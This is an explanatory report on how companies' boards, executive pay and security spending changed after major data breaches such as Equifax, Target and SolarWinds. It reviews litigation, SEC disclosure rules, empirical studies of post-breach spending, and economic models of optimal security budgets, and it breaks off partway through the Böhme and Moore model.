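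## Did boards change how they oversee security, and did it matter?

After the breaches, all four companies changed how their directors or senior managers oversaw security, and studies of larger samples find similar changes at other attacked firms. There is much less evidence that these changes prevented later breaches. Oversight still matters for judging the earlier budgets. Asking whether managers have fixed the problems auditors found costs very little, so a board's failure to ask can be better evidence of neglect than a small budget.

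### What the four companies changed

Equifax made some of the most extensive changes. It appointed four new directors, and its board adopted a framework for auditing the company's cybersecurity. Farshchi, the new security chief, had direct access to the chief executive and the board, whereas his predecessor had reported to the company's chief lawyer. Equifax also added a security goal to the bonuses of 3,900 employees.

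The audit framework addressed the lack of any follow-up to the 2015 audit. A quarterly count of unpatched flaws would have shown the directors whether managers were fixing them. A framework can specify what auditors test and report, but directors still have to act on the results.

The bonus goal covered roughly a third of Equifax's 11,000 or so employees. It therefore reached well below the executives, which was useful at a company that had left patching to individual developers. But a goal shared by thousands of people gives each of them little reason to work differently. Suppose an employee would lose $1,000 if the company missed the goal, and that careful work by this one person raises the chance of meeting it by half a percentage point (both figures are invented). The expected reward for that care is

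0.005 × $1,000 = $5.

The goal may have done more by giving managers a reason to press their staff about security. Its effect also depended on what Equifax measured. A bonus for few reported incidents would encourage people not to report them, while a bonus for installing patches quickly would be harder to earn by withholding reports.

Equifax's board was still giving technology considerable time eight years after the breach. Equifax's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the audit and technology committees held four joint meetings in 2025, as many as the full board held. This is some evidence against the decline in attention that Analysys Mason described, though a count of meetings does not show what the directors discussed. Equifax (2019) also reported one-on-one talks with holders of about 57 percent of its shares over the previous year, on subjects including board membership, risk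 management and executive pay. The company may have made some of its reforms partly to satisfy these investors.

Target's new chief information security officer reported to the chief information officer. This makes it easier to coordinate security with other computing work, but a chief information officer who has to finish projects on time may not want to pass on a warning that would delay one. Federal regulators ordered much of the change in board oversight at Capital One. SolarWinds' board set up a committee on technology and cybersecurity in 2021.

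### Why lawsuits put little pressure on directors

Shareholders who blame directors for a breach can vote against them or sue them, and some of Target's shareholders tried both. In May 2014 Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended voting against seven of Target's ten directors. It argued that the committees they sat on had failed to manage the risk of a breach. Shareholders re-elected all ten. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit after a special committee set up by the board advised against pursuing the claims.

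That lawsuit was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, a derivative suit over poor security has to pass two tests:

1. Shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the case itself. A court excuses them from asking if at least half of the directors would face a substantial likelihood of liability, because such a board could not judge the request fairly.
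2. Directors are liable for failed oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* gives the two forms this can take: failing to set up systems for monitoring important risks, or failing to act on known "red flags". Carelessness is not enough.

The suit against the directors of the hotel company Marriott failed these tests. In 2018 Marriott discovered a breach of its Starwood reservation database that exposed data on up to 500 million guests. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in October 2021, calling Marriott the "victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator" (Potter Anderson, *Firemen’s Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson*). The court saw a "flawed effort" by the board but no deliberate failure to act, according to Hogan Lovells' commentary of the same name.

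SolarWinds' directors won dismissal of a shareholder suit in September 2022, although the court was more critical of them. It called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service providers and the alleged oversight "far from ideal", as JD Supra's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Alleging Breaches Of Fiduciary Duty* reported. It dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts from which it could infer bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal on 17 May 2023 (SC Media, 2023).

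Morris James also noted that surviving oversight claims usually involve a company that broke the law. Weak security often breaks no specific law, so claims over it are unusually hard to win.

The dismissals are therefore weak evidence of how well the two boards had overseen security, because a board can act in good faith and still neglect security badly enough to harm its shareholders. The legal standard also gives directors more reason to set up an oversight system than to make it work well, since it is hard to argue that no system existed if a committee met occasionally and received a report. Regular reports carry some legal risk for directors, because a board that reads about a serious flaw and does nothing has ignored a known red flag. A cautious board might respond by fixing the flaw or by asking for vaguer reports.

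Shareholders may soon lose another way to press directors. In September 2026 the SEC proposed ending shareholders' federal right to put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether shareholders have that right.

### The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule

The SEC adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule in July 2023 and began applying it that December. The rule has two main parts:

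- Incidents. A company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US Attorney General can delay the report if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- Governance. Each annual report must describe how the company assesses and manages material cyber risks, how the board oversees them and what part management plays. It must also say whether such risks have affected the company materially or are reasonably likely to.

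The rule does not require a company to have a security committee or a CISO, or to publish its security budget. An investor can therefore learn which committee hears about security, and how, but still not know whether the company spends enough on it.

Five banking and securities groups asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal both parts. Their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), argued that companies' descriptions of their security governance had become so alike that they gave investors little useful information. It also argued that the descriptions could help attackers, for instance by naming officers whom a fraudster might impersonate. These complaints are somewhat at odds, because a description too generic to help investors usually won't help attackers much either, although an officer's name could be useful to an attacker even if it doesn't interest investors.

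SIFMA and the other groups had an interest in the outcome, since their members bear the cost of complying and already report confidentially to bank regulators. Their complaint about similar wording is still plausible, because firms that copy one another's security practices will probably copy one another's descriptions too. The groups also suggested that some companies had changed their internal processes to suit the rule. They meant this as a criticism, because a process chosen for an annual report may not be the safest one, but it could be an improvement for a company that had no process before.

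The rule remained in effect when the groups wrote, and the SEC was reviewing all its disclosure requirements. The disclosure proposals that A&O Shearman listed in November 2026 covered executive pay, less frequent financial reports and lighter duties for smaller companies, but not cybersecurity. The firm expected final rules in early 2027. Enforcement may weaken before the rule's text changes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026), the risk consultancy RANE warned that weaker oversight could lead some companies to invest less in security, though lawyers were still preparing for close scrutiny.

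The SEC's pay disclosure proposal could make security bonuses harder to see. Companies would generally have to publish pay details only for the chief executive and the finance chief, and no longer for the three other highest-paid executives, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*. They would still have to explain the material parts of executives' pay, so an outsider could probably learn of a large security goal in the chief executive's bonus, but probably not of one that applied only to the head of technology.

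### Executive pay after a breach

Two studies of executive pay after breaches seem to contradict each other. Kamiya and colleagues found that bonuses shrank as a share of chief executives' pay, while researchers at Warwick Business School found that chief executives were more likely to get a pay rise.

Kamiya and colleagues studied cyberattacks on listed American companies from 2005 to 2017. They counted only attacks by outsiders that exposed personal data, because state laws require companies to disclose those. Share prices fell an average of 0.84 percent, adjusted for the market, over the three days around the announcement. For the average attacked company, worth $58.93 billion, this was a loss of about $495 million.

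After an attack, boards granted chief executives fewer options and more restricted stock, but did not cut the total share of their pay that came in stock and options. Options encourage risk-taking because they are worth nothing if the share price ends up below a set level, however far below, while restricted stock keeps losing value as the price falls. The change therefore gave chief executives less reason to take risks.

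Kamiya and colleagues suggest that a board might cut a chief executive's bonus because it thinks management failed to prevent the attack or handled it badly. But many bonuses depend on sales, and sales growth fell for three years after attacks that exposed financial data. Some chief executives may therefore have lost part of their bonus for missing a sales target, without the board making any judgment about security.

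Daniele Bianchi and Onur Tosun, at Warwick, studied 41 listed American companies that had breaches between 2004 and 2016. The study covered every kind of breach the media reported, including stolen hardware and thefts by insiders. Chief executives of the breached companies were no more likely to lose their jobs, and several years later both their total pay and their incentive pay were more likely to have risen. Bianchi attributes this to firms investing in their existing management to fix structural flaws and repair the company's reputation.

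Both findings can be true of the same person, because Kamiya and colleagues looked at how pay was divided and the Warwick researchers looked at total pay. The invented pay package below, in millions of dollars, fits both findings.

| | Before the breach | Several years after |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Bonus | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Options | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Restricted stock | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Total | 10.0 | 12.0 |

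Total pay rises by 20 percent. The bonus falls from 20 to 15 percent of total pay, while stock and options together stay at 60 percent.

The samples and comparisons differ too. A board has less reason to punish a chief executive for a stolen laptop than for an attack that exposed millions of customers' financial details. In a sample of 41 companies, a few very large pay packages can also move the average. Average pay at companies without a breach fell by more than $2 million a year over the same five years, so a chief executive whose pay stayed flat would have done well by comparison. The study by Kamiya and colleagues is better evidence of how boards respond to outside attacks, because its sample contains nothing else. The Warwick study is more useful as a warning that a smaller bonus need not mean lower pay.

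The breached companies in the Warwick study also spent less on research and development and paid lower dividends for up to five years. Some of that money may have gone to security, but it could just as well have gone to lawyers and repairs, or the companies may have become more cautious. The finding complicates estimates of technology spending like Oyima-Antseleve's, which are based partly on research and development spending. A company that moved $20 million from research to security would appear on that measure to have cut its technology budget.

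### Did better oversight reduce later breaches?

The strongest sign that board oversight helps is Kamiya and colleagues' finding that companies whose boards already had a risk management committee were less likely to be attacked. They found no detectable difference based on the number of directors, the share of outsiders, or whether the chief executive also chaired the board. On this evidence, adding four directors at Equifax probably mattered less than what the board asked them to oversee.

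Share prices also did about 4 percentage points worse after an attack at companies that showed no sign of board attention to risk. For a company of the average size in the study, that is about $2.4 billion, far more than a risk committee costs. But the committee may not explain the whole difference. Large American banks must have one by law, and they also face regular inspections and tend to spend heavily on security. A company that sets one up voluntarily may already be more careful in other ways.

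Attacked companies were more likely to strengthen their boards' oversight of risk afterwards. Finding out whether this helped requires following them for longer. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) followed more than 8,000 listed American companies from 2005 to 2016 and found that they were more likely to replace their chief technology officer and to sell subsidiaries unrelated to their main business after a breach. Companies that sold subsidiaries had fewer repeat breaches, but replacing the chief technology officer had no significant effect, and Say and Vasudeva concluded that it was largely symbolic.

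The result for chief technology officers is compatible with Warwick's finding that chief executives usually kept their jobs. A board that wants to show it has acted can dismiss the technology chief with much less harm to the business than dismissing the chief executive. Replacing the technology chief might also help in ways the study could not detect, if the companies that did so had the worst problems to begin with. Selling subsidiaries may work because a smaller company has fewer systems to defend. At Equifax, for example, a new executive alone would not have simplified the company's complex systems.

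Breached companies also write more about cyber risk. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, compared 279 annual observations of breached companies with 279 of similar companies that had no breach. Both groups wrote more about cyber risk over time, but the breached companies' disclosures grew more. The difference appeared only after severe breaches and was larger when the media had covered the company's security more. Public scrutiny therefore seems to explain some of the extra disclosure.

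Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that breached companies that disclosed more were less likely to be breached again. They suggest that the disclosures may deter attackers by signalling stronger defences, but few attackers seem likely to choose targets by reading annual reports. More probably, the companies that wrote more about their risks had also done more to reduce them.

An earlier study by Li and colleagues found a link in the opposite direction, with companies that disclosed more about cyber risk later reporting more incidents. The two results are compatible. A company with a lot of valuable data has more risks to describe and attracts more attackers, so the length of its disclosures reflects the danger it faces. An increase in disclosure after a breach may instead reflect new effort.

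Better oversight can also make a company's record look worse, because researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discovers. Suppose a company has ten intrusions in a year and notices four. After its board demands better monitoring, it has six and notices five. Intrusions have fallen by 40 percent, but the number it notices has risen by 25 percent.

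## Do breached firms in general spend more, and does the spending help?

On average, firms do more about security after a breach than similar firms that have not been breached, but the typical response is far smaller than Equifax's. There is less evidence on whether the extra effort prevents later breaches. Most of that evidence favours spending before an attack rather than after one, though firms that spend early may also be more careful in other ways.

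### Why the famous cases mislead

Target, Equifax, Capital One and SolarWinds became standard examples because their breaches were unusually large and most of them announced large responses. An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 100 firms have breaches in one year. Ninety of them raise security spending by 2 percent, and the ten with the worst breaches raise it by 50 percent. The average rise is

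0.9 × 2 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent = 6.8 percent,

but someone who looks only at four of the ten worst cases will report 50 percent.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which firms increased security investment more after costly breaches and after breaches detected by outsiders. Outsiders alerted both Target and Capital One to their breaches, so this research suggests that the two companies were more likely than most breached firms to increase their security spending.

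Security budgets were also rising at firms that had not been breached, so researchers use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in spending at breached firms and subtract the change at similar unbreached firms over the same period. The result is a fair estimate of the breach's effect if spending in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the breach.

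### Security products before and after a ransomware attack

Hajizada and colleagues applied this method to ransomware attacks, in which intruders typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. They selected 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed an attack in 2019 or 2020 from a Temple University list of attacks on critical infrastructure. They matched each one with an organisation of similar size in the same narrowly defined industry, but with no known attack. A commercial database showed which of 507 security products each organisation was using in 2018 and in 2022.

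The researchers focused mainly on breadth, meaning how many different security jobs an organisation's products covered. They counted how many of the five functions in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each organisation covered, and how many of the database's twelve product categories. They also singled out four core categories: firewalls, control of user accounts, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security logs. The table gives the averages per organisation.

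| | Attacked, 2018 | Matched, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Matched, 2022 | Estimated effect of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 1.51 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 2.01 | 4.31 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.51 | 5.11 | 1.51 |

For the twelve categories, the calculation is

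(4.31 − 1.87) − (3.59 − 2.01) = 2.44 − 1.58 = 0.86.

On average, the attacked organisations added almost one more category than the matched ones, and about half a function more. The matched organisations did not expand at all in the core categories. These three differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

The estimated difference in the total number of products is 1.5 extra per attacked organisation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.3. This is not statistically significant, but it does not rule out an effect. Hajizada and colleagues give this measure less weight because a second firewall adds to the total without covering anything new.

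### What the equal starting point implies

In 2018 the organisations later hit by ransomware had almost the same security products as those that escaped it. The victims would have been visibly behind if ransomware mainly hit firms that had neglected security. The result is closer to the earlier example of the hundred shops, which all had the same budget and differed only in whether they were breached.

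By 2022 the attacked organisations had also overtaken their peers on all four measures. This is hard to explain as the correction of an unusually small security programme. It fits better with victims learning something from the attack that similar organisations had not learned, with insurers and regulators pressing the victims harder, or with overreaction.

But similar organisations set a low standard. In 2018, the average organisation in either group covered only one and a half of the five functions. Even in 2022, only 2 percent of sites in the whole database were recorded as having products for all five. Hajizada and colleagues call this "quite troubling", though they note that the database may be missing some products. The victims and the matched organisations may all have been spending too little, and the attackers may have reached only some of them.

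The study could also have missed a moderate gap between the groups. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the starting difference runs from about 0.6 fewer categories at the victims to about 0.4 more, and 0.6 is nearly a third of the matched organisations' average.

### What product counts leave out

Product counts are an imperfect guide to spending. An organisation that replaces three products with one package may cover more categories with fewer products, and pay either more or less than before. The counts also leave out staff, training and the speed of repairs. The database would have recorded Equifax's scanning and monitoring tools as products in use, although both failed in 2017. Equal product counts therefore cannot show that the victims had been equally careful.

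The matched organisations' average rose from 2.46 security products to 5.11, but the database changed its classification between 2018 and 2022, so they may not have doubled the number they used. The change matters less for the comparison between groups, because it applied to both.

Some of the matched organisations may have had attacks they did not disclose. If those attacks also led them to buy more security, the study understates the effect of an attack. It would also understate the effect if matched organisations copied the security purchases of competitors that were attacked.

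Hajizada and colleagues also report that victims moved towards the largest vendors and towards "platform" vendors, which sell products in at least two categories. Executives might choose a well-known supplier partly because the name reassures directors and customers. But this finding is less secure than the one about breadth:

- The vendor figures do not fit the product counts. In 2018 the matched organisations had an average of 2.46 security products, but 2.73 from the largest vendors alone.
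- The researchers used a logarithmic scale on which going from no platform product to one counts almost seven times as much as going from one to two. At least 24 of the 102 attacked organisations had none in 2018, so a few first purchases could have a large effect on the result.
- By 2022 the two groups had nearly the same average number of platform products, 7.31 and 7.25.

### Job advertisements after a breach

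Hiring is a part of the response that product counts miss. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked publicly reported breaches to a database of about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. The final version came out in 2025, but the more detailed figures here come from a 2022 draft, which compares 1,435 organisations that had a breach with more than 87,000 that did not, from six months before each breach to six months after.

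In a given month after a breach, firms were about two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job than they would otherwise have been. The 2025 version estimates that firms were willing to pay an average of $61,961 a year more in wages, including those of lawyers and public relations staff as well as security workers. That is less than half the $150,000 a year assumed earlier as the cost of one security specialist at Target and Equifax, and Equifax hired on a far larger scale.

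The draft also shows why a comparison group is needed. Breached firms advertised 31 percent more security jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also advertised 26 percent more jobs overall. Security's share of the advertisements therefore grew by only about 4 percent (1.31 ÷ 1.26 = 1.04).

Several further results suggest that the breaches caused the extra security hiring. Breached firms did not become more likely than other firms to advertise unrelated jobs. They also did not seek more security staff after losing paper files or portable devices, whereas the theft of digital data raised the chance that a firm advertised a security job by 3.6 percentage points. The increase grew from 1.3 points in the first three months to 3.4 in the next three, so some firms may still have been responding when the six-month window ended.

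The firms were also about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. In the 2025 version, Bana and colleagues report that firms often looked for public relations staff before security staff. This is some evidence that reputation management is a cause of post-breach spending, but a firm that has lost customers' data needs people to write to those customers and answer lawsuits. Hiring them does not show that the firm was neglecting to fix its security. Their pay is better classed as a breach cost than as security spending.

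Public attention seems to have shifted hiring toward security. In the draft, Bana and colleagues measured attention by internet searches and news coverage, and found that firms under sharply greater scrutiny increased their security hiring more than their legal and public relations hiring. Apart from the 21 largest breaches, media attention had little correlation with the number of records exposed, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the worst breaches both attracted the most attention and needed the most repair. If scrutiny does have this effect, the four famous companies had more reason than most to spend on security itself, so they are unrepresentative in this way too.

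Job advertisements probably miss part of the response, because a firm can also hire contractors or train existing staff. They may also overstate it when a firm never fills a post it advertises. Even so, the average response looks small. Almost all the breached organisations in the draft were service businesses, and these accounted for the whole increase. Firms that make goods showed no detectable response.

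### What firms cut or postpone

Some firms pay for post-breach security by cutting back on other work. *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "failure learning", where an organisation changes to improve, and "threat rigidity", where it becomes more cautious and resists change. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary of the study, breached firms showed signs of both, raising the intensity of their IT investment but starting fewer new IT projects.

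These two results are compatible. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on IT, including $20 million on new projects. After a breach, it spends $56 million, but only $12 million on new projects. Its IT budget has risen by 12 percent, while its spending on maintaining and protecting existing systems has risen from $30 million to $44 million. An outsider who saw only the total would underestimate how much the company's priorities had changed. The response also delays new projects, and that loss doesn't appear in any security budget. SolarWinds made a similar trade-off when it put security improvements ahead of new features.

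Breached firms may also cut research spending. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, studied 355 listed American firms from 2004 to 2024. After a firm disclosed a breach, its research and development spending fell by the equivalent of 2 to 3 percent of sales. The average firm spent 11 percent of sales on research, so a typical firm with $1 billion of sales would cut its $110 million research budget by $20 million to $30 million.

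The researchers argue that firms cut risky long-term projects to show investors that they are focusing on stability and security. The result points in the same direction as the Warwick study of 41 companies. But Rana and colleagues did not measure security spending, so the firms may have spent the money on lawyers or kept it as cash. Some of their estimates also look too large to take literally. For high-technology firms, they found an additional fall in research spending equal to 13 percent of sales, which is more than the average firm's whole research budget.

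Small firms may increase security spending less than large ones after a breach, but the evidence is limited. *Unaware, unfunded, untrained and unsupported* (Rombaldo Junior, Becker and Johnson) reviews 132 studies of security at small and medium-sized businesses and states that "no research has observed" a substantial increase in security budgets after an attack. It cites only a British survey with a sample of 20 for this, so the statement mainly shows that few researchers have studied the question.

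Small increases would also be easy to miss at such firms. In one British study in the review, small businesses spent no more than £10,000 a year on security. If one of them doubled its budget after an attack, the increase would not pay for an employee, so it would not appear in a study of job advertisements.

### Does the spending prevent breaches?

The best-known comparison of early and late security spending is Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), which examined investments in American healthcare made before a failure and in response to one. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary, proactive investments led to fewer later breaches, lower costs for notifying patients and others, and better value for money.

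There are good reasons to expect this. A firm that spends after an attack often concentrates on the weakness the attackers used, but the next attackers may use a different one. A firm that plans ahead can choose the improvements that most reduce its overall risk, and avoids the breach that would have prompted reactive spending.

But this kind of comparison can make reactive spending look less effective than it is, because firms that have had a breach may already have been at higher risk. Suppose a security system halves any hospital's yearly chance of a breach. One group of hospitals buys it before any breach and lowers its risk from 4 percent to 2 percent. Another group buys it after a breach and lowers its risk from 12 percent to 6 percent. The late buyers then have breaches three times as often as the early buyers, even though the system cut their risk by 6 percentage points instead of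 2. Researchers can adjust for a hospital's size and type, but they can't easily adjust for unmeasured risks.

The study of Israeli firms by Gandal, Moore and colleagues addresses a related problem, whether firms buy security products before or after a breach. Hajizada and colleagues describe the study as "robust causal evidence" that security products adopted before an incident make a breach significantly less likely. Their judgment is not independent, because three of the study's four authors also worked on the ransomware paper.

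This finding seems to conflict with the equal starting point in the ransomware study. If products prevent attacks, the victims should have had fewer of them in 2018. But a modest benefit would be hard to see in samples of that size. Suppose half of all firms own a product that cuts their chance of an attack by a quarter. The share of victims that own it would be

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43,

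or 43 percent, compared with about 50 percent of other firms. In two groups of 102, chance alone often produces a gap of 7 percentage points. A product could therefore be well worth buying, and victims could have been somewhat less likely to buy it, without the ransomware study detecting either.

More security products may also achieve little if the rest of the organisation does not change. Li followed 260 listed American companies over eight years in *Where is IT in Information Security?* and concluded that investing only in security measures may not prevent breaches effectively, and that companies also needed broader IT investment and greater awareness of security. This supports counting part of Equifax's general technology rebuild as protection, and it is consistent with Target's failure to act on alerts.

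Whether a security measure helps also depends on how a firm adopts it. Bana and colleagues describe research by Angst and others, which found that security technology did less to prevent breaches when adoption was symbolic, meant mainly to look responsible to outsiders, than when it was substantive. Bana and colleagues compare symbolic adoption to putting up an alarm company's sticker without installing the alarm.

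It is much less clear whether the extra products and staff that follow a breach prevent the next one. The ransomware and job advertisement studies measured how firms responded, but not how many later attacks succeeded. Say and Vasudeva counted repeat breaches, but they examined the sale of subsidiaries and the replacement of technology chiefs, not security budgets.

Comparing breached firms that spent a lot with those that spent little would not show whether the spending helps either. Costly breaches tend to produce larger increases in spending, and some breaches are costly because the firm's defences were poor. The firms that spend most may therefore keep having more breaches than those that spend little, even if the spending reduces their risk. A fairer test would use firms that spent more for a reason unrelated to their own risk, such as a security law that took effect in their state several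 years before neighbouring states adopted it.

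## Could a small security budget before a breach have been rational?

A firm can have good reasons for a small security budget before a breach and a much larger one afterwards. The breach may be its first real evidence that its risk is high, or the firm may have been waiting for attacks to show which defences were worth buying. A budget can also be rational for the firm but far too small for society. Economists have modelled all these situations. In each model, a small budget is rational only under certain conditions, and outsiders can sometimes check whether a breached firm met them.

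### The best budget for a known risk

Lawrence Gordon, who gave Congress the rule for valuing a single security investment, published a model of the whole budget with Martin Loeb in 2002. Krutilla et al. (2021) call it foundational in research on the costs and benefits of reducing cyber risk. In the model, a firm spends an amount z on security, and its chance of a breach is

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β.

Here v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing on security, and α and β measure how well security spending works. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before. If S is the chance of a breach with a security budget of z, and a breach would cost the firm L, the firm's expected cost is S × L plus z. The best budget minimizes that total.

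When β is 1, an extra dollar saves αvL ÷ (αz + 1)² dollars of expected loss. The firm should keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens at

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α.

Take an invented firm that would lose $1 billion in a breach and has a v of 3.8 percent a year. Let α be 0.1 per $1 million, so that the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. In millions of dollars, the best budget is

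(√(0.1 × 0.038 × 1,000) − 1) ÷ 0.1 = 9.5.

The firm deliberately accepts the remaining 1.9 percent chance of a breach each year because spending another $10 million on security would reduce its expected loss by only $6.6 million.

A security budget should be compared with the expected loss, which is $38 million a year if the firm spends nothing. The best budget is a quarter of that, or $9.5 million, although it would look reckless after a breach that cost $1 billion. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016), Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of breach formula the best budget never exceeds the expected loss divided by e (about 2.718), or roughly 37 percent of it. When β is 1, the ceiling is 25 percent, so no value of α would justify spending more than $9.5 million on this risk. Higher values of β bring the ceiling closer to 37 percent.

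The 37 percent rule depends on how spending reduces risk. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to many more formulas for that relationship, but Willemson and Hausken found exceptions. For example, if a $20 million system removed the whole risk and anything cheaper did nothing, the firm should buy it, although it costs 53 percent of the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm makes a single decision, knows its risk, and faces attackers who do not react to its defences. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, relaxed some of these assumptions. They allowed for attackers who move to another target, for limits on how far a firm can change its chance of being attacked, and for spending that reduces both the chance of a loss and its size.

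Few firms know v, α or L, and most of the security chiefs Moore and colleagues interviewed did not calculate a return. The model can therefore show that a budget was defensible, but not that managers chose it for good reasons.

### How much can one breach teach?

Now suppose the firm's managers do not know v. They think there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 20 percent and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 2 percent. The average is

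0.1 × 20 percent + 0.9 × 2 percent = 3.8 percent,

so they set the same $9.5 million budget as before. Then the firm has a breach. A breach is ten times as likely if v is 20 percent, so the managers should now put the probability of the higher figure at

(0.1 × 0.20) ÷ 0.038 = 0.53.

The security they had already bought does not affect this result, because in the model it reduces both chances by the same proportion. The new average risk is about 11.5 percent, and the best budget rises to $23.9 million.

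| What the managers believe | Average risk with no spending | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | 3.8 percent | $9.5 million |
| After one breach | 11.5 percent | $23.9 million |
| Certain that the risk is 20 percent | 20 percent | $34.7 million |

Rational updating has increased the budget 2.5-fold, and the managers made no earlier error. But even if investigators proved that the risk was 20 percent, the best budget would be only about 3.7 times the original, so new information about the risk could not fully explain a tenfold increase at this firm.

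These multiples depend on the invented figures. One breach would justify doubling the budget if α were 0.4, and multiplying it by 3.7 if α were 0.05. Managers may also learn from the breach how large a loss can be. If they learned that the next one would cost $2 billion, the best budget after the breach would be $37.9 million, four times the original.

The managers' initial beliefs matter even more. If they had put the chance of the higher risk at one in a hundred, they would have started with a budget of $4.8 million, and becoming certain that the risk was 20 percent would have justified a 7.3-fold increase. A company could therefore excuse a very large jump in spending by claiming afterwards that it had thought a high risk almost impossible. Outsiders should ask what evidence it had for that belief, especially if similar firms had already lost data.

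The managers could also have paid for an audit. With an accurate one, they would have spent $34.7 million if v was 20 percent and $4.1 million if it was 2 percent. The firm's average cost, counting both security spending and expected losses, would have fallen from $29.0 million to $24.4 million a year, so the audit was worth up to $4.6 million for one year's decision. As in the shop example, managers who passed up an audit costing much less than that cannot defend the small budget by saying that they learned the risk from the breach.

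Updating also implies that most of the increase should last. If the firm spends $23.9 million a year and has no breach for five years, its managers should become slightly more optimistic, but the best budget falls only to about $22 million. Updating therefore doesn't explain why a firm would drop back to $10 million within two or three years, as in the cycle Analysys Mason described. The firm may have overreacted at first, neglected security again once public attention faded, or finished a one-time repair, which the model does not distinguish from yearly spending.

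### When waiting pays

A firm that knows it is uncertain may do better by delaying part of its spending. Economists call the right to invest later a real option. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn used an invented company to apply the idea to security in 2003, and Gordon and colleagues later worked through the example again.

The company has set aside $1.5 million for basic security, and its security chief wants another $1 million to hire consultants for the rest of the year. The fee is nonrefundable and is the same whenever they start. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which figure is right.

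If it hires them immediately, it can expect to gain

12 × $120,000 − $1 million = $440,000.

If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the higher figure is right. Its expected gain is then

0.5 × (11 × $200,000 − $1 million) = $600,000.

Waiting is worth $160,000 more than spending now, so the finance chief is right to refuse the request, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the company will suffer a costly month and then spend the money. If that happens, its security budget will rise from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, or by 67 percent. Critics would probably infer neglect from the refused request, the loss and the sudden increase.

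Waiting can save the company from a bad purchase. There is a 50% chance that the consultants would save only $40,000 a month, in which case hiring them for the year loses $520,000 and waiting avoids that loss. If the higher figure is right, waiting loses the company $200,000 in the first month. If that first-month loss would be more than $520,000, the company should hire them at once. The argument for waiting is therefore much weaker when a single attack can do great damage.

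The example also makes delay look better than it would be in practice, because one month settles the question completely. A real firm could wait for years without learning whether it was safe or merely lucky. It also learns nothing unless someone watches for attacks and reports what they find, so a firm with poor monitoring has a weak claim to have been waiting for information.

Gordon and colleagues add an alternative to waiting. Suppose the company can join a free group in which similar firms exchange details of their breaches, and that this information lets it predict the consultants' savings with 85 percent accuracy. It should then hire them immediately if the prediction is favorable and wait if it is not, which raises its expected gain to $646,000. This beats waiting regardless of the prediction as long as the accuracy is above 72 percent. Where such a group exists, a firm has less excuse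 for waiting until it has suffered a breach of its own. Target joined a group of this kind, for financial firms, only after its breach.

Elsewhere in the same 2015 collection, Gordon and colleagues treat the jumps in security spending at Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony as evidence of private underinvestment. But their own example shows that such a jump could also follow a sensible decision to wait. Distinguishing underinvestment from sensible waiting would require knowing what the companies had expected to learn by waiting and what losses they had risked in the meantime.

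### Letting attackers show the weak points

Böhme and Moore (2010) offer a different reason for starting with few defences. Their firm knows all the possible threats and the price of each defence, but it isn't sure which attack is cheapest to carry out. Each round of their model goes as follows:

1. The firm decides which threats to defend against, beginning with the attacks it expects to be cheapest.
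2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack still open and carries it out if it would be profitable.
3. If there is an attack, the firm loses money but learns where its weakest point was.
4. In the next round the firm can block that attack, and the attacker looks for another.

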